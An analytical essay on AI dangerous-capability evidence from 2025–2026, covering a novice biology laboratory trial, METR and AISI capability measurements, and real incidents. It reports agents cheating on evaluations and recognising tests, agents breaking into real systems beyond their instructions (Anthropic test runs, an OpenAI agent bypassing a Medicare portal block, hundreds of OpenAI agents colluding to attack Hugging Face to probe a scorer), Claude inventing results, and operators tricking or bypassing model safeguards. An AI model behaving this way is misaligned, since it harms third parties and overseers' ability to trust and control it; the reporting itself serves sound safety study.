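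Under this rule, doubt alone can trigger the safeguards, so the designation marks when Anthropic lost confidence in the model's safety. The model could have reached the dangerous level earlier, later or not at all. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Preparation also affected when Anthropic activated its safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had begun work on them because it expected an upcoming model to need them. Having them ready made it easier to be cautious. A developer without them would have faced a much harder choice between delaying a release and convincing itself that the model was safe.

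Anthropic used separate AI programs, called classifiers, to monitor what users asked and what the model replied, and to block a narrow range of answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop long, connected assistance with a whole project, and Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. This fits Amodei's 2023 argument that the danger came from a model that could fill in one missing step after another.

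OpenAI's "High" designation of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 was also precautionary, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices dangerous help. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, and that model's system card, *GPT-5*, repeats the explanation almost word for word.

By the companies' own thresholds, dangerous biological capability had arrived at both by the summer of 2025, but neither claimed to have shown that its model gave novices the ability in question. At the time, a trial in a laboratory near Boston was testing something close to that.

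### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest experiment of this kind between June 26 and August 22, 2025, just as Amodei's two-to-three-year window began. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and four out of five were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

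Participants could attend up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a well-equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to work out for themselves how to reach each goal. The models included Claude Opus 4, o3 and, from August 7, GPT-5, all with their safety classifiers switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI had placed some of these models under special safeguards because the companies couldn't rule out uplift.

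The study's main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not close to statistically significant.

Nine successes in total are too few to show that AI was useless. Suppose that AI really doubled a novice's odds of success. Without AI there were 5 successes and 71 failures, which gives odds of about 0.070. Doubling these gives 0.141, and the success rate would then be

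0.141 ÷ (1 + 0.141) ≈ 12%

or nine or ten of the 77 people. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would miss a real doubling almost two times out of three. Its chance of detecting a tripling was 73%.

The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At a 40% success rate, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did, so the trial is good evidence against an effect that large.

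The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62, which would mean it makes success more than two and a half times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is usually a reason for some suspicion, but other versions of the calculation gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

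The intermediate steps showed clearer signs that AI helped. The AI group did better than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.

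The pattern in this trial fits poorly with the usual argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard for beginners because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. AI was less useful in a task that depended on exact written details, although text was supposed to be its strength. The models often got those details wrong, and participants who used them chose the correct materials no more often than the others did.

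Hands-on skill still mattered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because people learn a technique better by watching it than by reading about it. At the end, people in the AI group thought the models were less useful than they had in the second week, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so encouraging participants to ask more questions might not have changed the result.

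The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined group could take a year and recruit somebody with training. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested were also soon out of date.

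The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which has an interest in the answer. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main question in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares those forecasts with the results for the three core tasks.

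| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The overall median forecast for the AI group was 27%, which implied about 21 successes, roughly five times the actual number.

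The virologists did worst, mainly because they overestimated beginners. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, a smaller effect than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. People who have spent years in a laboratory may have forgotten how much they had to learn, or may have imagined a more capable beginner. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups are noisy, and Parry and colleagues cautioned against firm conclusions from one result.

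Forecasters in the institute's two surveys erred in opposite directions. In the virology survey, they expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the top team. In the laboratory survey, they expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of whether experts were complacent or alarmist about biology. The two results are compatible because the first concerned what a model could answer and the second concerned what beginners could do with it.

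Experts in the virology survey said that the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched the top team. AI had done so by April 2025, yet the panel that forecast the laboratory trial later that year still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two panels had different members and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But they suggest that the milestone looked more alarming in advance than it did after AI had passed it. It's also possible that many of the second panel didn't know about the o3 result.

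The trial changed forecasters' views only a little. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the trial ruled out a huge effect but not a moderate one.

The forecasters also considered hypothetical results from a repeat in 2026. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold advantage for novices in the laboratory would roughly double the estimate, presumably because an attacker also needs other things, including a motive.

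The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they did so in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a trial of the same size. The forecasters agreed remarkably closely, given that they had just been surprised and that nobody had yet tried the models in this way.

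### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on the trial from the summer of 2025 for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. The models had changed a great deal since that trial, so it remained unclear whether the forecast of 7% was right.

The evidence of uplift was much stronger for tasks done at a computer. The same review covers a 2026 study in which novices worked through eight sets of biology tasks with no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That is far above the estimate of 1.4 for a typical laboratory task, though the two figures come from different tasks and different models. The biology capability had clearly arrived by 2026 if uplift at a computer is enough, but this had not been shown if the person must also make something work in a laboratory.

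Agents may narrow that gap because they can do some of the work themselves instead of explaining it to a beginner. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on tasks combining biology with software, found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts. An OpenAI model from 2025 also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot followed to complete a routine task. A novice using such a robot would need less manual skill than the participants near Boston did, but would first need access to one.

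The test excluded questions that a model refused to answer. This is sensible for measuring ability, but the scores do not show what a member of the public could get from a model with its safeguards on.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median expert on a task about evading the checks that companies make before they supply synthetic DNA. Experts in the virology survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also resisted attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate may be too optimistic if AI can help people evade that screening, although suppliers can also improve their checks.

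Anthropic's 2026 thresholds separated ordinary chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic treated the lower threshold, CB-1, as reached. In June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that neither model had crossed CB-2. But it also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The novices in the laboratory trial don't represent attackers with resources. The September review points out that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and are better at spotting wrong answers. Half of the trial's participants came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so the trial couldn't show how much AI would help people with practical training.

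## The growth of coding, hacking and agent skills, 2024–2026

Coding and hacking are easier to track than laboratory skill because a computer can automatically verify the results of many of the tasks. Evaluators can give the same tasks to each new model and compare scores over several years.

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's unredacted research figures, keeps the best-known record of this kind. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

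### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has five main steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The January 2026 set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
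3. It connects the model to tools and lets it attempt each task six times.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, so a horizon means little unless its success rate is also given.

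The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. The people METR times have no background in the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for half a day. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

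### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

METR (2026) published new estimates in January after enlarging its set of tasks. The table adds two models that it measured later.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
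| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

The January figures are probably a little high for the newer models, because in March METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent values by up to 20%. That error is small compared with the overall growth. The horizon grew about sixtyfold, or nearly six doublings, in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

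METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles depends on where the trend starts. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This looks like acceleration, but the choice of tasks also affects the result. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks.

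The last two rows are much less certain than the others. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had few of those left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With these tasks, METR could not tell whether the model's true horizon was 20 hours or 100.

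In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some runs, the model found hidden information about how METR would score its work. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when they needed judgement. METR asked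 the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The long time horizons are therefore evidence of fast growth in well-defined technical work, but much weaker evidence of growth in deciding what work is worth doing.

### Forecasts that were too low

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. If the trend since 2019 continued, the longest horizon would be slightly less than 20 hours by December, but she set her forecast higher in case growth had sped up.

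Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Her median forecast is also above the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably, so they cannot measure the size of her error.

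Forecasters also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. They forecast a score of 14% for 2026, and models reached 33%. The benchmark changes over time, so the two figures may refer to different sets of problems, and the size of the error is uncertain.

### Results on real research work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, unlike most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures for the company's own research, which is closer to ordinary work. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

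So in October the agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The comparison is between two companies' models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, compared with 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

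The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He pointed out that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

His point about the level of ability is convincing, but his point about growth depends more on the success rate he chose. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could complete at these low success rates had more than doubled in seven months. Agents can improve quickly at work they usually fail without becoming dependable at easier work, and an 80% horizon mostly measures dependability. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should care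 more about the 80% figure, while someone worried about an attacker may care more about the lower rates, because an attacker can often try again.

### Britain's hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies METR's method to hacking. It tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. To compare models over time, it also limits how much text a model can process on each task.

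AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a hacking horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate. METR had estimated a horizon of about two hours for the same model on METR's own tasks, but at a 50% success rate, so the two figures don't show that the model was worse at hacking than at METR's tasks.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by eight and the second by about 34. Part of the revision may come from the period chosen, since the newer estimate starts in late 2024 and AISI's earlier data went back to 2023. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

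Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, and it gave no new doubling time. It was also running out of hard tasks, with only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and without the limit on text it solved the sixth every time too.

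AISI's cyber ranges are longer tests in which a model must work its way through a simulated network. In late 2025, models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage range but rarely completed the other two. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

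A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed that network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that range before.

A small gain in reliability at each step can make progress look sudden, as in a biology project with many steps. If a model had only one try at each of 32 equally hard steps, it would complete the network in about 3% of attempts with a 90% success rate per step, and in about 60% of attempts with a 98.4% success rate.

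Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI then spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company called Zero Energy with a separate administrator's workstation and encrypted internal traffic. It expected the test to last at least a few months.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reached the goal in all 12 attempts. The average attempt took 15 hours and cost about $168, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a Guardian report. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had also succeeded every time, but far more slowly. Earlier OpenAI models had never succeeded.

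AISI tested the model with its protections against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network was simpler than a real company's and had no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the model would have been detected. But the National Cyber Security Centre thought Zero Energy was probably better defended than many real company networks. If so, the result is a serious warning for badly defended companies, but weaker evidence of the risk to well-defended ones.

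### OpenAI's ratings for hacking and self-improvement

OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability rose with their test results. It rated GPT-4o Low in 2024. In February 2026 it gave the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary rating of High. On September 1 of that year it said that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

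OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, a model's ability to help build better AI. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the ratings Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models are Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement.

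| Category | GPT-4o, August 2024 | First treated as High | First judged Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Biology and chemistry | Low | July 2025 | Not by November 2026 |
| AI self-improvement | Low (as "model autonomy") | November 2026, among released models | Not by November 2026 |
| Persuasion | Borderline Medium | OpenAI stopped rating it in April 2025 | – |

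OpenAI described Astra as the first model at High for self-improvement that it was "deploying externally". An unreleased model could have reached that level earlier, so November 2026 is the latest possible date at which OpenAI's models reached High.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes one of the tests behind the Critical rating, which used recently disclosed flaws in web-browser software. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and even Sol reached 50.5%. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

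The evidence on self-improvement is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the central estimate that capabilities were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

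Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The case for steady acceleration depends partly on unreleased models. METR's access to them makes its estimate more credible than a company's own claim, but people without that access cannot repeat the calculation.

Future ratings may be harder to trust. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, its scores may be a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

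### Whether these skills grew fastest

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the best single source for comparing capabilities, because the same institute tested hacking, software work, self-replication, and biology and chemistry. It covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. AISI found rapid improvement in every area but did not rank the areas.

The scores are percentages and cannot exceed 100%, so comparing raw gains would be misleading. A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 45% to 90% both double the score. One rough solution is to convert each score into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and calculate how many times the odds grew.

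| Skill | Earlier score | Later score | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone early in a security career | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 | More than 10 times |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | More than 12 times |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | More than 28 times |
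| Open-ended biology questions | About 23%, 2022 | About 61%, 2025 | About 5 times |

The two biology scores come from AISI's statement that models went from 40% below its expert baseline of 38% to 60% above it. By this calculation, hacking and agent skills grew faster than biological knowledge, and the hacking and software gains also took less time. But some of the difference may come from the tests, because scores jump more sharply when a test's tasks are all about equally hard than when their difficulty varies widely.

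Measured against human experts, models were further ahead in biological knowledge than in hacking in 2025, though their hacking skill was growing faster. Models first beat biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024, and by 2025 the best were almost 90% better than experts at written troubleshooting of laboratory work. In hacking, it was 2025 before AISI tested a model that could complete even one task requiring more than ten years' human experience.

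Hacking skills probably did not improve faster than coding skills. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas beyond software, such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas but very different horizons, and its data for many of them were weaker. Fast growth was therefore common to many computer tasks, including hacking.

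The 2026 evidence suggests more clearly that dangerous hacking capability is arriving before dangerous biological capability. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI's rating of its models' hacking capability rose from below High to Critical, while its biology rating stayed at High. In the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, success on the browser test rose by 22 percentage points. Mowshowitz reports that over the same period, scores on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability fell slightly, and there was only a little progress on its tests for Critical. These results agree with the longer trend, but they are limited evidence. They cover one developer over two months, and a model might hold back if it recognises a biology test.

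Nobody has published a comparable series for persuasion. AISI plots persuasiveness against the computation used to train a model rather than its release date, so its chart gives no doubling time. The large experiments of 2025 and 2026 used different participants, issues and comparison groups. Persuasion also has no obvious equivalent of a time horizon, because a longer conversation isn't necessarily a harder one, and a change of opinion on a 100-point scale cannot keep doubling.

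The gap in the evidence is even wider for laboratory work. AISI found that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure when they used AI instead of the internet alone, but this result covers only the written plan. AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. The trial near Boston found no link between heavier use and better results in its cell-growing task, and it can't show a rate of growth because it is a single measurement.

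## The first serious incidents, 2025–2026

By May 2026, when AISI was running out of hard hacking tasks, people had been using AI to break into real networks for about a year. In June 2025, Anthropic identified an attacker who used Claude to break into networks and directed its work closely. That September, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002, whose operators left far more of the work to the model.

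In spring 2026, AI developers' own agents began entering real organisations' systems during tests, although the developers did not intend it. These incidents differed from misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm deliberately. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the person running it may want only a test score or a statistic, which the agent gets in a way that nobody authorised. Blocking criminals' accounts does not prevent this, because the developer is running the agent in its own laboratory.

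The early rankings often missed this distinction, and Amodei, who did discuss agents that act on their own, expected them only after biology.

### People who used AI to attack

GTG-1002's targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators misled Claude by posing as security staff doing legitimate tests. They decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

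Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work is hard to interpret. It was based on the number, pace and pattern of requests, so a routine scan may count as much as a decision to break into a ministry. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the software around Claude. Some security researchers doubted at the time that the campaign was that autonomous. They could check little of Anthropic's account because the company named no victims and published no technical traces for other defenders to look for.

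Anthropic's own findings partly support the doubters. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. They mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI saved skilled attackers a lot of labour, but weaker evidence that it gave them abilities they had lacked. Anthropic did not quantify the damage.

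Anthropic used 37 labels of the same type as GTG-1002 in its September 2026 misuse report, but the labels alone don't show how many of the labeled cases involved hacking.

On November 16, 2026, Google reported what it thought was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents that found software flaws and wrote code to exploit them without human help. The hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. People built the system and had a purpose for it, so "fully automated" refers only to the technical work.

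The misuse case involving the most personal data also came to light that month. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* describes "Operation Snowball", in which an unknown Chinese-speaking operator bypassed the safeguards on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash and used it to target a European telecommunications provider and 13 affiliated companies. In just over two weeks, the AI agent gained access to millions of patient records and copied thousands of customer records.

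Anna Pham, who discovered the operation and founded the nonprofit Malbear Labs, said that the operator mostly checked progress and set the next goal, sometimes in messages only two words long. But she stressed that the agent was not rogue, because it did exactly what the operator had set it up to do. The incident was therefore a case of misuse, even though the agent worked with very little supervision.

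The most dramatic claim, and the least supported, comes from David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He said that attackers using more than 30 types of agents broke into a customer's systems, stole data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and that the company noticed about four and a half hours later. IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* points out that he did not name the company and that nobody has independently verified his account.

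### Developers' agents in real systems

The incidents with developers' agents became public in a different order from the one in which they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents and three organisations | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred database rows, and malicious code on 15 systems |
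| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–12, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | Access to some internal datasets, theft of credentials, and compromised servers |

The Hugging Face incident was the last of the three, though someone following the news would have thought it came first. Google's Gemini also entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The article calls that test the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April.

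Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, six of which, or about one in 23,500, had led Claude into real systems. Even at this low rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect a few such incidents.

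All six runs used hacking puzzles on practice machines. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Its instructions did not limit where it could look for the solution.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation and published malicious software. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

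Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). That seems fair for the open connection and the false assurance about the internet. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had correctly identified the situation and kept attacking. Still, the incidents are imperfect examples of agents exceeding their instructions, because the agents had been told to attack something.

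The Medicare case is clearer because the task had nothing to do with hacking. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent got around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal held no personal medical records.

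The Australian government was angrier about the delay. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI noticed the breach in August but did not report it until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. The public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered the most serious of the intrusions by developers' agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

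About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit was not exploitable. They divided up the work of finding a way to cheat. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the agents went ahead.

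The explanation for the models' attack changed as investigators learned more. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure, on July 21, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the answers they needed but thought the scorer would reject those answers as cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

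The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police.

When Hugging Face published that account on July 16, it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or who was behind it. It considered that someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, which would have been misuse. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the source was its own test. Early reports can easily put an incident in the wrong category because the break-in looks the same to the victim either way.

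In December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get credentials for the company's cloud computing accounts, and related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Although the article calls the agent autonomous, it is also unclear whether a person sent it to steal credentials.

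OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face made the attack public. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

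These incidents were a mild version of a danger Amodei had put in his long-term group in July 2023, autonomous systems that people struggle to control. The attack began two weeks short of three years after his testimony, and Anthropic's first incidents came about three months before the attack. Both fell within the two to three years he had given for large-scale biological misuse. The agents were trying to pass tests, though, and nothing in these incidents resembles the threat to humanity that he placed at the far end of the long-term group.

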